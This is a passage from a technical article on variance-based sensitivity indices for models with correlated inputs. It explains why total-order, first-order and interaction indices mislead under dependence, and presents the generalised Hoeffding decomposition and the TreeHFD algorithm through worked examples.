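T_i = (1 − r) / (10(1 + 8r)) = 0.0012

Any one sensor predicts 91% of the output variance. Removing one sensor loses only about 0.1% of the variance, because the other nine predict its reading almost perfectly. The ten total-order indices therefore sum to just 0.012, although the output depends only on these ten inputs. Removing nine sensors would lose 9% of the variance, and removing all ten would lose all of it.

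Small total-order indices for single inputs therefore do not add up to a small index for the group. Hart and Gremaud demonstrate this with the function 20X_1 + 16X_2 + 12X_3 + 10X_4 + 4X_5. Its inputs are normal with variance 1. In the most strongly correlated version, input 1 has a correlation of 0.5 with inputs 2 and 3 and 0.8 with input 5, inputs 3 and 5 have a correlation of 0.3, and input 4 is independent of the rest. The indices follow from the covariance matrix:

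| Input | Coefficient | S_i = T_i, independent inputs | S_i, correlated inputs | T_i, correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.001 |

Correlation exactly reverses the total-order ranking of the first four inputs. Input 4 ranks first because no other input can substitute for it. Input 1 has by far the largest coefficient, but its total index is small because the other inputs predict 96.4% of its variance. The total index of inputs 1 and 2 together is 0.42, about 15 times the sum of their separate total indices. If the inputs were independent, the joint index could not exceed that sum.

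Hart and Gremaud argue for using T_i only to simplify a model. They warn that strong dependence may hide the most important inputs from someone trying to find them. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) still uses the total index to compare two correlated groups of parameters, arguing that the group with the larger index contributes more information that the other cannot supply. With two groups, the total and closed indices give the same ranking, since each group's total index is 1 minus the other's closed index.

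For three or more groups, the same paper warns that a group may have a large index merely because it is correlated with an influential one. This warning applies to the first-order index. The total index T_i is zero for a group that the function ignores, for any number of groups, so the greater risk with T_i is that an influential group looks unimportant.

### The four indices of Mara and Tarantola

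Neither index fully describes an input's contribution, so Mara and Tarantola proposed in *Variance-based sensitivity indices for models with dependent inputs* (2012) to report the contribution separately with and without the input's dependence on the others. With Annoni, they developed the idea further in *Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* (2015) and applied it to a model of radioactive substances moving through rock.

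The method replaces the dependent inputs with independent ones by means of the Rosenblatt transform. For three continuous inputs taken in the order 1, 2, 3, the new variables are

U_1 = F(X_1)

U_2 = F(X_2 | X_1)

U_3 = F(X_3 | X_1, X_2)

where each F is a cumulative distribution function. U_1 is the fraction of the distribution of X_1 that lies below the observed value. U_2 is the same for X_2, but only among cases that share the observed value of X_1. A U_2 of 0.9 means that X_2 is unusually high for that X_1. Whatever value X_1 takes, U_2 is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of U_1, and the same argument applies to U_3. The transform is reversible, which allows the analyst to write the output as a function of U_1, U_2 and U_3 and calculate ordinary Sobol' indices for them.

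For two normal inputs, one can use a standard normal variable W in place of U_2, with X_2 = rX_1 + √(1 − r²) W. The sum X_1 + X_2 then becomes

Y = (1 + r)X_1 + √(1 − r²) W

The two terms are independent, with variance shares of (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.9, the share is 0.95 for input 1 and 0.05 for the remainder of input 2. Reversing the order of the inputs swaps these shares. The first input's share includes all the variance that both inputs could predict, while the last input's share includes only the variance that the other cannot predict.

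Mara and Tarantola use a first-order and a total-order index for input i in each position. These are the full indices when i comes first and the independent indices when it comes last. Iooss and Prieur show that the full first-order index is S_i and the independent total index is T_i.

The values below are for input 1 at r = 0.9. The formulas for the product come from *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018).

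| Function | Full first-order (S_1) | Full total | Independent first-order | Independent total (T_1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 + X_2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X_1X_2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

For the sum, the first-order and total indices are equal within each pair, so the false indication of an interaction disappears. For the product, they differ by 0.10 in both pairs. Iooss and Prieur state that the first-order index never exceeds the total index of the same pair, because both are ordinary Sobol' indices of independent variables.

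The word "independent" can mislead. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) describes the independent first-order index as the effect of an input through the computational model alone, "as if it were independent of the other input parameters". But if the inputs of X_1 + X_2 were independent, each would have an index of 0.5. The value of 0.05 measures only the effect of the small part of X_1 that X_2 cannot predict.

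With three or more inputs, an input in the middle of the order keeps what it shares with the inputs after it but loses what it shares with those before it. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders. For d inputs, Mara and Tarantola use only d rotations of the original order, so that each input comes first once and last once. According to Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, this takes 4dN model runs, where N is the number of rows, or 40,000 runs for ten inputs and 1,000 rows.

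Even the full total index of the first input can change when the inputs after it swap places. Suppose that X_1, X_2 and X_3 are each standard normal, and that the correlation between X_2 and X_3 is 0.9 when X_1 is positive and −0.9 when it is negative. The output is X_2, which is independent of X_1. In the order 1, 2, 3, X_2 depends only on the second new variable, so the full total index of input 1 is 0. In the order 1, 3, 2, the transform rebuilds X_2 from X_3, adding 0.9X_3 when X_1 is positive and subtracting it when X_1 is negative, so the full total index of input 1 is 0.81. This does not happen when the inputs are jointly normal.

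Chastaing and colleagues object that an earlier decorrelation method by Mara and Tarantola depends on the order of the inputs, so it requires a lot of computation and is hard to interpret. Other papers still use the distinction between the two kinds of index. *Polynomial chaos expansion for sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* argues that the distinction applies to any global sensitivity measure, and *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses all four indices to study fairness in machine learning.

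### Which input to measure more precisely

Factor prioritisation is choosing the input whose uncertainty is most worth reducing. If "reducing" means learning the input's exact value, S_i is still the right index to use when inputs are dependent, because it also accounts for the information X_i provides about the other inputs.

Dependence between inputs changes the value of a second measurement. For X_1 + X_2 at r = 0.9, measuring one input removes 95% of the variance, and measuring the other removes the remaining 5%. At r = −0.9, the first measurement removes 5% and the second removes the remaining 95%. An analyst who can measure two inputs should therefore compare the closed indices of pairs rather than pick the two inputs with the highest S_i.

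Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque tested a different kind of reduction. They summed three normal inputs with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Input 1 had a correlation of 0.75 with each of the other two, whose correlation with each other was 0.15. They then cut each standard deviation by 20%, one at a time, and left the correlations unchanged.

| Input | S_i | T_i | Output variance after the cut (2.06 before) |
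|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0004 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.0085 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0236 | 1.60 |

X_1 has the highest first-order index, but shrinking its spread reduced the output variance the least. The paper concludes that neither the four indices nor Shapley effects, which share the variance among the inputs, are a reliable way to answer the prioritisation question. However, learning the exact value of X_1 would lower the output variance from 2.06 to an average of 0.10, a larger reduction than learning either of the other inputs would give. Learning X_1 also gives information about X_2 and X_3, whereas shrinking the spread of X_1 leaves their spreads unchanged.

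The ranking by T_i matches the outcome of this test here, but it does not always do so. In Hart and Gremaud's five-input function, the same 20% cut works best on input 1, which has the second-lowest total-order index. Iooss and Prieur assume that correlation makes it impossible to change the variance of one input on its own. Where an analyst can change it, recalculating the output variance under the new distribution is safer than relying on any index.

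### Which input can be fixed

Factor fixing means finding inputs that can be held constant with little effect on the output. For independent inputs, Sobol′'s guarantee gives at least an even chance that the error from fixing X_i is below 3T_i. This guarantee fails when inputs are correlated. For X_1 + X_2 at r = 0.9, 3T_1 is 0.15, but the smallest possible error, from fixing X_1 at its mean, is 1/3.8 = 0.26. For 10X_1 − 9X_2 with inputs that are always equal, T_1 is 0, but the error from fixing X_1 at its mean is 100.

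When inputs are correlated, Hart and Gremaud recommend replacing X_i with its expected value given the other inputs, which is a better substitute than a constant. In the first case, replacing X_1 with 0.9X_2 reduces the error to 0.05, which is exactly T_1. In the second, replacing it with X_2 reduces the error from 100 to 0. Hart and Gremaud also tried this on a nonlinear function of ten inputs, where they replaced the four least influential. The error fell as the correlations grew, and it came close to the lowest possible value when many inputs were strongly correlated.

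No substitute for input i built from the other inputs can have an error below T_i. A useful upper limit on the error is much harder to find. Even replacing input i with its conditional mean can create input combinations that are rare in the data, where the function may behave very differently. A small T_i shows that a good approximation without input i exists, but an analyst who wants to keep the original network has to measure the error of the particular substitute.

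Iooss and Prieur use "fixing" in another sense. They set X_i to a value and draw the other inputs from their conditional distribution, which amounts to selecting the cases where X_i has that value. For the function Y = X_1 at r = 0.9, overwriting the unused X_2 with a constant changes no output, but selecting cases with the same X_2 lowers the output variance from 1 to 0.19. T_2 is zero and does not reflect this reduction, while the full total index of X_2 is 0.81. Iooss and Prieur therefore require both total indices to be zero before treating an input as irrelevant.

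Deciding whether several inputs can be fixed together requires the total index of the whole group. Each of the ten sensors looks dispensable on its own, and an analyst who dropped every input with a T_i below 0.01 would drop them all. Hart and Gremaud suggest estimating T_i for each input, which takes (d + 1)N runs, and then using the known correlations to choose groups to test, each of which takes N more runs. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) also bases its selection method on the total index. Cho and Joseph build on that method with a forward and backward search, which reassesses the inputs as the selected set changes and so can keep one of several near-duplicates.

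## Whether the interaction index still measures interaction

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) lists Sobol' indices among the techniques for detecting interactions. The index for the interaction between two inputs, S_12, is the pair's closed index minus S_1 and S_2. When the inputs are correlated, S_12 can be far from zero for a function that only adds them, and zero or negative for one that multiplies them.

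### The premise that fails

The usual argument that a large S_12 shows a network combining two inputs runs as follows:

1. If a network adds a function of X_1 to a function of X_2, the closed index of the pair equals S_1 + S_2, so S_12 is zero.
2. The measured S_12 is clearly not zero.
3. Therefore the network does more than add. It combines the two inputs.

The reasoning is valid, and with enough data the measurement can be as precise as one likes. The trouble is the claim about additive networks, which holds only for independent inputs. Let Y = g_1(X_1) + g_2(X_2). If the inputs are dependent, the variance of Y includes a covariance between g_1 and g_2, and X_1 also predicts part of g_2:

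Var(E[Y|X_1]) = Var(g_1) + 2 Cov(g_1, g_2) + Var(E[g_2|X_1])

The same holds for X_2 with the roles exchanged. Subtracting both from Var(Y) = Var(g_1) + Var(g_2) + 2 Cov(g_1, g_2) leaves

Var(Y) S_12 = −2 Cov(g_1, g_2) − Var(E[g_2|X_1]) − Var(E[g_1|X_2])

Every term on the right is zero under independence. Under dependence they generally do not cancel, although the function has no interaction.

### The sum and the product

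For Y = X_1 + X_2 with standard normal inputs and correlation r, the covariance of the inputs is r, and E[X_1 | X_2] and E[X_2 | X_1] each have variance r². The interaction term Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | X_1]) − Var(E[Y | X_2]) is therefore −2r − 2r², and dividing it by Var(Y) = 2(1 + r) gives S_12 = −r.

Hart and Gremaud give the same value for positive r. They also give the classical formula's pair term, −r(X_1 + X_2), which is meant to capture interaction but is a sum of single-input functions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive a similar term for any linear function of two correlated normal inputs.

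For the product Y = X_1X_2, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give an output variance of 1 + r². The best prediction from X_1 alone is rX_1², which has variance 2r², and the same applies to X_2. Hence

S_12 = 1 − 4r²/(1 + r²) = (1 − 3r²)/(1 + r²)

| Correlation r | S_12 of X_1 + X_2 | S_12 of X_1X_2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
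| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.79 |

At r = −0.5, the sum of the inputs has a higher interaction index than their product. At r = 0.9, both indices are strongly negative and close together. If the inputs are always equal, each one alone determines the output, so both first-order indices are 1 and S_12 = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for every function whose output varies.

*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) points out that a negative number cannot be a percentage of variance. Positive values are no safer to interpret as percentages, because a misleading one can look plausible, as the 0.9 in the top row does.

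### Overlap lowers the index and cancellation raises it

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, explain both signs with a formula that covers non-additive functions too. Let g_1 + g_2 now be the sum of single-input functions that comes closest to f on the joint distribution, in mean squared error, and let h be the remainder. Then

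Var(Y) S_12 = Var(h) − Var(E[g_1|X_2]) − Var(E[g_2|X_1]) − 2 Cov(g_1, g_2)

Only Var(h) comes from interaction, and it can only raise the index. The next two terms measure how much of each input's contribution the other input could predict, and they can only lower the index. The covariance lowers the index if the two contributions tend to rise and fall together, and raises it if they tend to cancel.

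König and colleagues use exam scores to illustrate overlap. Doing the homework adds four points, and studying for at least ten hours adds another four. Half the students do each, and the two are correlated at 0.5. The scores have a variance of 12, and either behavior alone explains 9 of that. The interaction index is therefore (12 − 9 − 9)/12 = −0.5.

In one example of cancellation, homework adds four points to a student's score and a review session adds two, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session (correlation −0.5). Attendance alone predicts nothing, because attendees gain two points from the session but lose two on average by being less likely to have done the homework. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the variance of 3, or 75%, and the two together explain all of it. S_12 is therefore 0.25, even though the session adds the same two points whether or not a student did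 the homework.

The sign of the index depends on the correlation between the inputs' contributions to the output, not between the inputs themselves. For X_1 − X_2 the index is +r, so a negative correlation between the inputs makes it negative. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), using a related interaction measure, reports a strongly negative interaction between two inputs of a fire-spread model that have a strong negative correlation. This would fit inputs that push the output in opposite directions.

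Real interactions can also have a negative index. Suppose a student gets eight points for doing the homework or studying ten hours, and nothing extra for doing both. This is a logical OR, so each activity adds points only if the student doesn't do the other. S_12 would be 1/3 if the two activities were independent, but it is −0.2 with the correlation of 0.5 from the first example.

The opposing effects can cancel exactly. König and colleagues take Y = X_1 + X_2 + √6 X_1X_2, with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5. The interaction contributes 0.26 to the index, overlap removes 0.07 and the covariance removes 0.19, which leaves zero. Both first-order indices are 0.5, the same as for X_1 + X_2 with independent inputs, so no formula that uses only first-order and closed indices can distinguish the two cases.

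### Uncorrelated pairs are not safe either

The interaction index can be unreliable even for two inputs that are independent of each other. An example is Y = X_1 + X_2X_3, which Iooss and Prieur study with X_1 and X_3 correlated and X_2 independent of both. With standard normal inputs, the variance of Y is 2.

The function multiplies X_2 by X_3 and has no term containing both X_1 and X_2. But X_1 helps to predict X_3, so the best prediction from X_1 and X_2 together is X_1 + rX_1X_2, which does contain their product. The pair therefore has an interaction index of r²/2, or about 0.41 at r = 0.9. X_2 and X_3, which do interact, have an index of 0.5. Someone ranking the pairs by this index would find two interactions of similar strength, one of them spurious.

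To rule this out, the pair must also be independent of all the remaining inputs. Few pairs are likely to meet that condition in a network with many correlated inputs.

### The gap between the total-order and first-order index

Analysts who cannot afford to estimate every pair often look at the gap T_i − S_i instead, which measures an input's interactions when the inputs are independent. With two inputs, T_1 is always 1 − S_2, so

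T_1 − S_1 = 1 − S_1 − S_2 = S_12

The gap is therefore wrong in the same way. For the sum it is −r, and for the product it falls from 1 to −0.79 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. With more than two inputs, the gap still equals the sum of all interaction indices that involve input i, but when inputs are correlated these indices can have either sign and cancel. In X_1 + X_2X_3 at r = 0.9, the gap for X_3 is −0.31, although X_3 affects the output only through its interaction with X_2.

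König and colleagues studied the same gap on real data, using the actual target instead of a network's output. They measured the predictive power lost by leaving out one feature, which corresponds to T_i, and separated it into the feature's power on its own, an interaction part and a dependence part. In a data set of 6,496 wines, residual sugar was one of the two most important features by this measure, but mainly in combination with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on the quality score, which cancel unless the model includes both features. Citric acidity was among the best predictors on its own, yet leaving it out reduced predictive power very little, because it shares most of its contribution with volatile acidity.

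For California house prices, longitude and latitude also mattered far more in combination with other features than alone. This was mostly real interaction, because it takes both coordinates to identify a location. A large positive gap is therefore consistent with either explanation.

### Computing the index under the product distribution

A natural response is to remove the dependence before computing the index. The inputs are independent under the product distribution, so the original argument holds again. S_12 is 0 for X_1 + X_2 and 1 for X_1X_2, whatever the correlation in the data. Il Idrissi and colleagues define "pure interaction effects" this way and multiply the resulting shares by the output variance on the real distribution.

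There is some evidence that marginal sampling, which draws the features left out of an explanation unconditionally, finds the right interacting pairs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares it with conditional sampling, which draws those features from similar data points. In a synthetic test with correlated features, marginal sampling identified the interacting pair more accurately. On real data sets, the choice of sampling method changed the share of interaction by at most 0.07, although it changed the feature rankings more. The conditional samples matched only the two features most correlated with the one under study, so the small difference is weak evidence that the choice rarely matters.

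An analyst who takes this route has to use the product distribution throughout. The framework of Fumagalli and colleagues also allows a mixture, which uses marginal sampling for the left-out features but computes the variance over the real data. For an additive function of two inputs, the resulting interaction score is twice the covariance of their contributions. For X_1 + X_2 at r = 0.9, the score divided by Var(Y) is +0.47 instead of 0.

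Fumagalli and colleagues applied this version to a tree-based model of California house prices. Latitude and longitude had a negative score, which they interpret as redundancy. In an additive function, however, a negative score means that the two inputs' contributions tend to cancel, and near-duplicate inputs that the function adds together have a positive score.

Even when the product distribution is used throughout, the index may mainly describe the function on input combinations that never occur. For example, let Y = X_1 + X_2 + (X_1 − X_2)², where the inputs are readings from two sensors that normally agree. The squared term is large only when the sensors disagree. They often disagree under the product distribution, where the interaction accounts for 40% of the variance. On real data with a correlation of 0.9, the whole squared term contributes 2% of the variance.

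### Interaction in the function and interaction on the data

These numbers disagree because "interaction" has two meanings. In one sense, interaction is a property of the function alone, present when the effect of X_1 depends on X_2. Butler and colleagues measure it with the mixed second derivative of the function, averaged along a path from a reference input to the input of interest. This average is zero for every additive function, regardless of how the inputs are distributed. The product-distribution index also measures interaction in this sense, although its size depends on the range and spread of each input.

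In the other sense, interaction is a property of the function together with its data. It is the part of the output that no sum of single-input functions can reproduce on the joint distribution, which is the remainder h in the formula of König and colleagues. They emphasize that h depends on the dependence between the features as well as on the function. For X_1X_2, its share of the output variance is

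Var(h)/Var(Y) = ((1 − r²)/(1 + r²))²

This share is 1 without correlation, 0.36 at r = 0.5 and 0.01 at r = 0.9. It falls because the product equals (X_1² + X_2²)/2 − (X_1 − X_2)²/2. When the inputs nearly agree, the last term is tiny, and the rest is a sum of terms that each depend on one input.

All three measures are shown below for a correlation of 0.9.

| Function | S_12, joint distribution | S_12, product distribution | Share of variance no sum can reproduce on the data |
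|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 + X_2 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| X_1X_2 | −0.79 | 1 | 0.01 |
| X_1 + X_2 + (X_1 − X_2)² | −0.86 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The joint-distribution index compares how well two inputs predict the output together with how well they predict it separately. At this correlation, its value mostly reflects the information the two inputs share for all three functions, so it measures neither kind of interaction.

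For two inputs, one can estimate the last column by fitting an additive model to the network's outputs on real data and dividing the model's test error by the output variance. The estimate is too high if the fitted model is worse than the best possible additive model. With more than two inputs, König and colleagues divide the inputs into two groups and allow any interaction within each group, so the remainder contains only interactions between the groups.

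The relevant sense of interaction depends on the question. Someone replacing the network with a simpler additive model for the same data needs the remainder h, while predicting what happens if one sensor fails requires knowing how the function behaves away from the data.

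## Variance decompositions built for dependent inputs

Subtracting first-order indices from a closed index fails under dependence because E[Y|X_1] includes all the information X_1 carries about the other inputs. The generalised Hoeffding decomposition instead splits the function into terms first, under a condition that allows for dependence, and then calculates shares of variance.

Ferrere and colleagues trace the decomposition's central condition to a 1994 paper by Charles Stone on spline regression, and credit Huang with making it explicit in 1998. In 2007, Giles Hooker framed the decomposition as an optimisation problem, in which one finds the terms that satisfy this condition and whose sum is closest to the function under the joint distribution of the inputs.

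### Hierarchical orthogonality

A function can be split into single-input and interaction terms in many ways unless the terms must satisfy some condition. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, which also equals −x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2). The single-input term for x_1 increases with x_1 in the first form but decreases in the second.

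The classical decomposition makes all terms uncorrelated with each other. This is too strict for dependent inputs, since even the obvious terms of X_1 + X_2 are correlated whenever the inputs are. Hierarchical orthogonality requires only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its own inputs. For example, the pair term f_12 must have mean zero and be uncorrelated with every function of X_1 alone and every function of X_2 alone. The terms f_1 and f_2 may be correlated, because neither term's input set contains the other's.

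For two inputs, a short argument shows why this is enough for uniqueness:

1. Take two splittings of the same function that both meet the condition, and subtract one from the other. The differences d_0, d_1(X_1), d_2(X_2) and d_12(X_1, X_2) add up to zero.
2. Multiply this sum by d_12 and take expectations. Since d_12 is uncorrelated with the other three, only E[d_12²] remains, so d_12 is zero.
3. The single-input terms have mean zero, so d_0 is zero too.
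4. This leaves d_1(X_1) = −d_2(X_2). Unless X_1 and X_2 have some exact fact in common, a function of one can equal a function of the other only if both are constant. Their mean is zero, so the constant is zero.

The result reduces to the ordinary Hoeffding decomposition when the inputs are independent. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the classical formula, an alternating sum of conditional expectations, no longer gives the right terms when the inputs are dependent. They also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice and that a different condition could lead to a different decomposition, so the terms are unique only under the chosen condition.

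### When the decomposition exists

Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists and is unique under a condition on the joint density. For every division of the inputs into two groups, the joint density must everywhere be at least some fixed positive fraction of the density the inputs would have if the two groups were independent. This holds, for example, if the density stays between two positive constants over a box-shaped range. The inputs can then be strongly correlated, but every combination of values inside the box must be possible. Correlated normal inputs do not meet the condition. If r is positive, the joint density where X_1 is very high and X_2 very low is a vanishing fraction of what it would be under independence.

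Il Idrissi and colleagues replace the density condition with two assumptions. The first, non-perfect functional dependence, requires that two groups of inputs share no exact information beyond the inputs that belong to both. A temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit violates it. Two inputs that always have the same sign but are otherwise unrelated also violate it. Neither determines the other, but a function that returns 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones could be attributed to either input, so step 4 of the argument fails.

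The second assumption, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, limits how strongly groups of inputs can be related. It requires a certain matrix, with ones on its diagonal, to be positive definite. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the highest correlation that any function of one group can have with any function of another, after removing whatever depends only on inputs the two groups share. For two inputs, the assumption means that this highest correlation is below 1. For two normal inputs, the highest correlation equals the absolute value of their correlation r, so the assumption holds unless they are perfectly correlated.

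With more inputs, the assumption is much stricter than its name suggests. It fails, for example, for three normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The part of the matrix for single inputs then has three ones on the diagonal and six entries of −0.5 elsewhere. These nine entries sum to zero, but the entries of a positive definite matrix always have a positive sum. For ten equally correlated normal inputs, the same calculation rules out any correlation of 1/9 or more. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and X_1 + X_2 + X_3 still splits into its three terms at a correlation of 0.5. But the theorem does not guarantee a decomposition for every function of many strongly correlated inputs. For such data, the density condition is often more useful.

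### Structural and correlative contributions

Because some terms remain correlated, the output variance is no longer the sum of the terms' variances. It also contains covariances, and each term receives its own share of them:

Var(Y) = Σ [Var(f_u) + Σ Cov(f_u, f_v)]

The outer sum runs over all non-empty sets u, and the inner sum over all sets v that neither contain u nor lie inside it. Il Idrissi and colleagues call Var(f_u) the structural contribution of u and the sum of covariances its correlative contribution. Chastaing and colleagues add the two and divide by Var(Y) to get a generalised sensitivity index for each u, and these indices always sum to 1.

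A correlative contribution is negative when a term tends to cancel the others. The table gives both parts as shares of Var(Y) for standard normal inputs.

| Function | r | Structural (input 1, input 2) | Correlative (input 1, input 2) | Generalised index (input 1, input 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 + X_2 | 0.9 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| X_1 + X_2 | −0.9 | 5, 5 | −4.5, −4.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
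| X_1 + 2X_2 | −0.9 | 0.71, 2.86 | −1.29, −1.29 | −0.57, 1.57 |
| X_1 | 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 10X_1 − 9X_2 | 0.9 | 5.26, 4.26 | −4.26, −4.26 | 1, 0 |

At r = −0.9, the two terms of X_1 + X_2 each have variance 1, but they nearly cancel, so the output variance is only 0.2 and each structural share is 5, or 500%. In the third row the generalised index itself is negative, because X_1 cancels more of the variation in 2X_2 than it adds. The indices sum to 1, but they are not ordinary shares of a whole.

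In the last two rows, the functions X_1 and 10X_1 − 9X_2 have the same generalised indices, 1 for X_1 and 0 for X_2, although the second function depends heavily on X_2. In that function, the structural share of X_2 is 4.26, which the covariance share cancels exactly. Reporting only the generalised index hides this dependence, so the structural and covariance shares have to appear side by side.

An input that the function ignores has no terms, so both of its contributions are zero. This improves on the first-order index, which is 0.81 for the unused X_2 when Y = X_1 and r = 0.9. Il Idrissi and colleagues also define a dependence effect, which for a single input is the variance of the difference between f_i and the centred conditional expectation E[Y|X_i] − f_0. For X_2 this is also 0.81, so its first-order index comes entirely from dependence.

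### The product of two correlated inputs

For X_1 + X_2 the decomposition is immediate. The terms are X_1 and X_2, and the interaction term is zero at every correlation short of perfect. For X_1X_2, Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, gives the terms for standard normal inputs:

f_0 = r

f_i = r(X_i² − 1)/(1 + r²)

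f_12 = X_1X_2 − r − f_1 − f_2

One can check the condition directly. Given X_1, the product has mean rX_1², and X_2² − 1 has mean r²(X_1² − 1). The conditional mean of f_12 is therefore

r(X_1² − 1) − r(X_1² − 1)(1 + r²)/(1 + r²) = 0

The same holds given X_2. Each single-input term has variance 2r²/(1 + r²)², and the covariance between the two is 2r⁴/(1 + r²)². Subtracting both variances and twice the covariance from Var(Y) = 1 + r² leaves (1 − r²)²/(1 + r²) for the interaction. As a share of the output variance this is

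((1 − r²)/(1 + r²))²

| r | Structural, each input | Correlative, each input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.273 | 0.221 | 0.011 |

The last column matches the share of variance, given earlier for the same product, that no sum of single-input functions can reproduce. With two inputs, these shares are always equal because f_12 is defined to be uncorrelated with every such sum. The share in the last column cannot be negative, unlike the index obtained by subtraction.

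### Whether a product can be 1% interaction

The interaction share of X_1X_2 falls from 100% at r = 0 to 1.1% at r = 0.9, even though the function multiplies its inputs the same way at both correlations. The decomposition may therefore seem to remove the interaction by definition.

Bénard defends the result with the reluctance principle, under which a decomposition should include an interaction only if lower-order terms are not enough. At r = 0.9, a sum of two parabolas reproduces 98.9% of the variance of the product. Someone who sees only data from this distribution has little reason to prefer the product to the sum. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026) reach the same conclusion for X_1 + X_1X_2 in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*. As the correlation approaches 1, the inputs become redundant and the function no longer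 needs an interaction term.

The difficulty appears when the inputs have opposite signs. At X_1 = 2 and X_2 = −2, the product is −4. With r = 0.9, the constant and the two single-input terms add up to about 3.9, so f_12, which accounts for 1% of the variance, must be about −7.9, enough to change the sign of the output.

The decomposition does not remove the interaction in this example. The formula for f_12 contains X_1X_2 with a coefficient of 1 at every correlation, and only the variance of f_12 shrinks. "1% interaction" therefore correctly describes interaction on the data, but using it to describe the function itself changes what "interaction" means. An analyst who has f_12 can evaluate it on unusual inputs, which is impossible with the index alone.

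### TreeHFD: estimating the terms from data

When inputs are dependent, no general formula computes the decomposition's terms from conditional expectations. Il Idrissi and colleagues name estimation as the first main obstacle to using their indices. An earlier algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues handles tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of many decision trees, but it requires a known input distribution. Bénard's TreeHFD needs only a data sample.

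A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts a constant in each, so its terms can also be constant within boxes. TreeHFD handles each tree separately:

1. For each input, collect all the values at which the tree splits. They divide the input's range into intervals, and combining the intervals of several inputs gives a grid of cells.
2. Take the sets of inputs that occur together along the tree's paths, by default up to pairs. Give each set's term one unknown value per cell.
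3. Choose the values that minimise two sums of squares. One is the difference between the tree's prediction and the sum of the terms. The other is the violation of hierarchical orthogonality, measured by how far a pair term's average is from zero within each interval of either input.
4. Add up the terms over all trees.

Step 3 is an ordinary least-squares problem. The computation grows linearly with sample size but can grow exponentially with tree depth, so the method best suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees. Bénard proves that for a fixed ensemble the estimates converge to the ensemble's decomposition, with the input density averaged over each cell. Strong correlation leaves many cells without data, and TreeHFD fills each empty cell with the value of a neighbouring cell. The estimated interaction is therefore least reliable for combinations of input values that the correlation makes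 rare.

The main test uses six normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The function is sin(2πX_1) + X_1X_2 + X_3X_4, which does not depend on the last two inputs. Bénard trained boosted trees and random forests on 5,000 noisy observations, repeated the experiment ten times, and compared the estimated terms with the exact ones. The baseline was TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm that calculates Shapley values for trees and can also separate pairwise interactions. The mean squared errors appear below next to the variance of each exact term, calculated from the formulas above.

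| Term | Variance of the term | TreeHFD, boosted trees | TreeHFD, random forest | TreeSHAP, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| X_2 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| X_3 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| X_1 and X_2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| X_3 and X_4 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

With boosted trees, TreeHFD's error on each interaction is about 9% of the term's variance, compared with 60% to 78% for TreeSHAP. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 observations, TreeHFD's total error fell from 0.55 to 0.14, while TreeSHAP's stayed near 1.2. TreeSHAP was not designed to estimate this decomposition, so the comparison is little evidence of its quality for other purposes. TreeHFD decomposes the fitted model, so its results also reflect whatever the model failed to learn, as in the random forest's large error on X_3 and X_4.

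A correlation of 0.5 is also a fairly easy case. At 0.9, the variance of each interaction term would be only 0.02, half the size of the 0.04 error found at 0.5.

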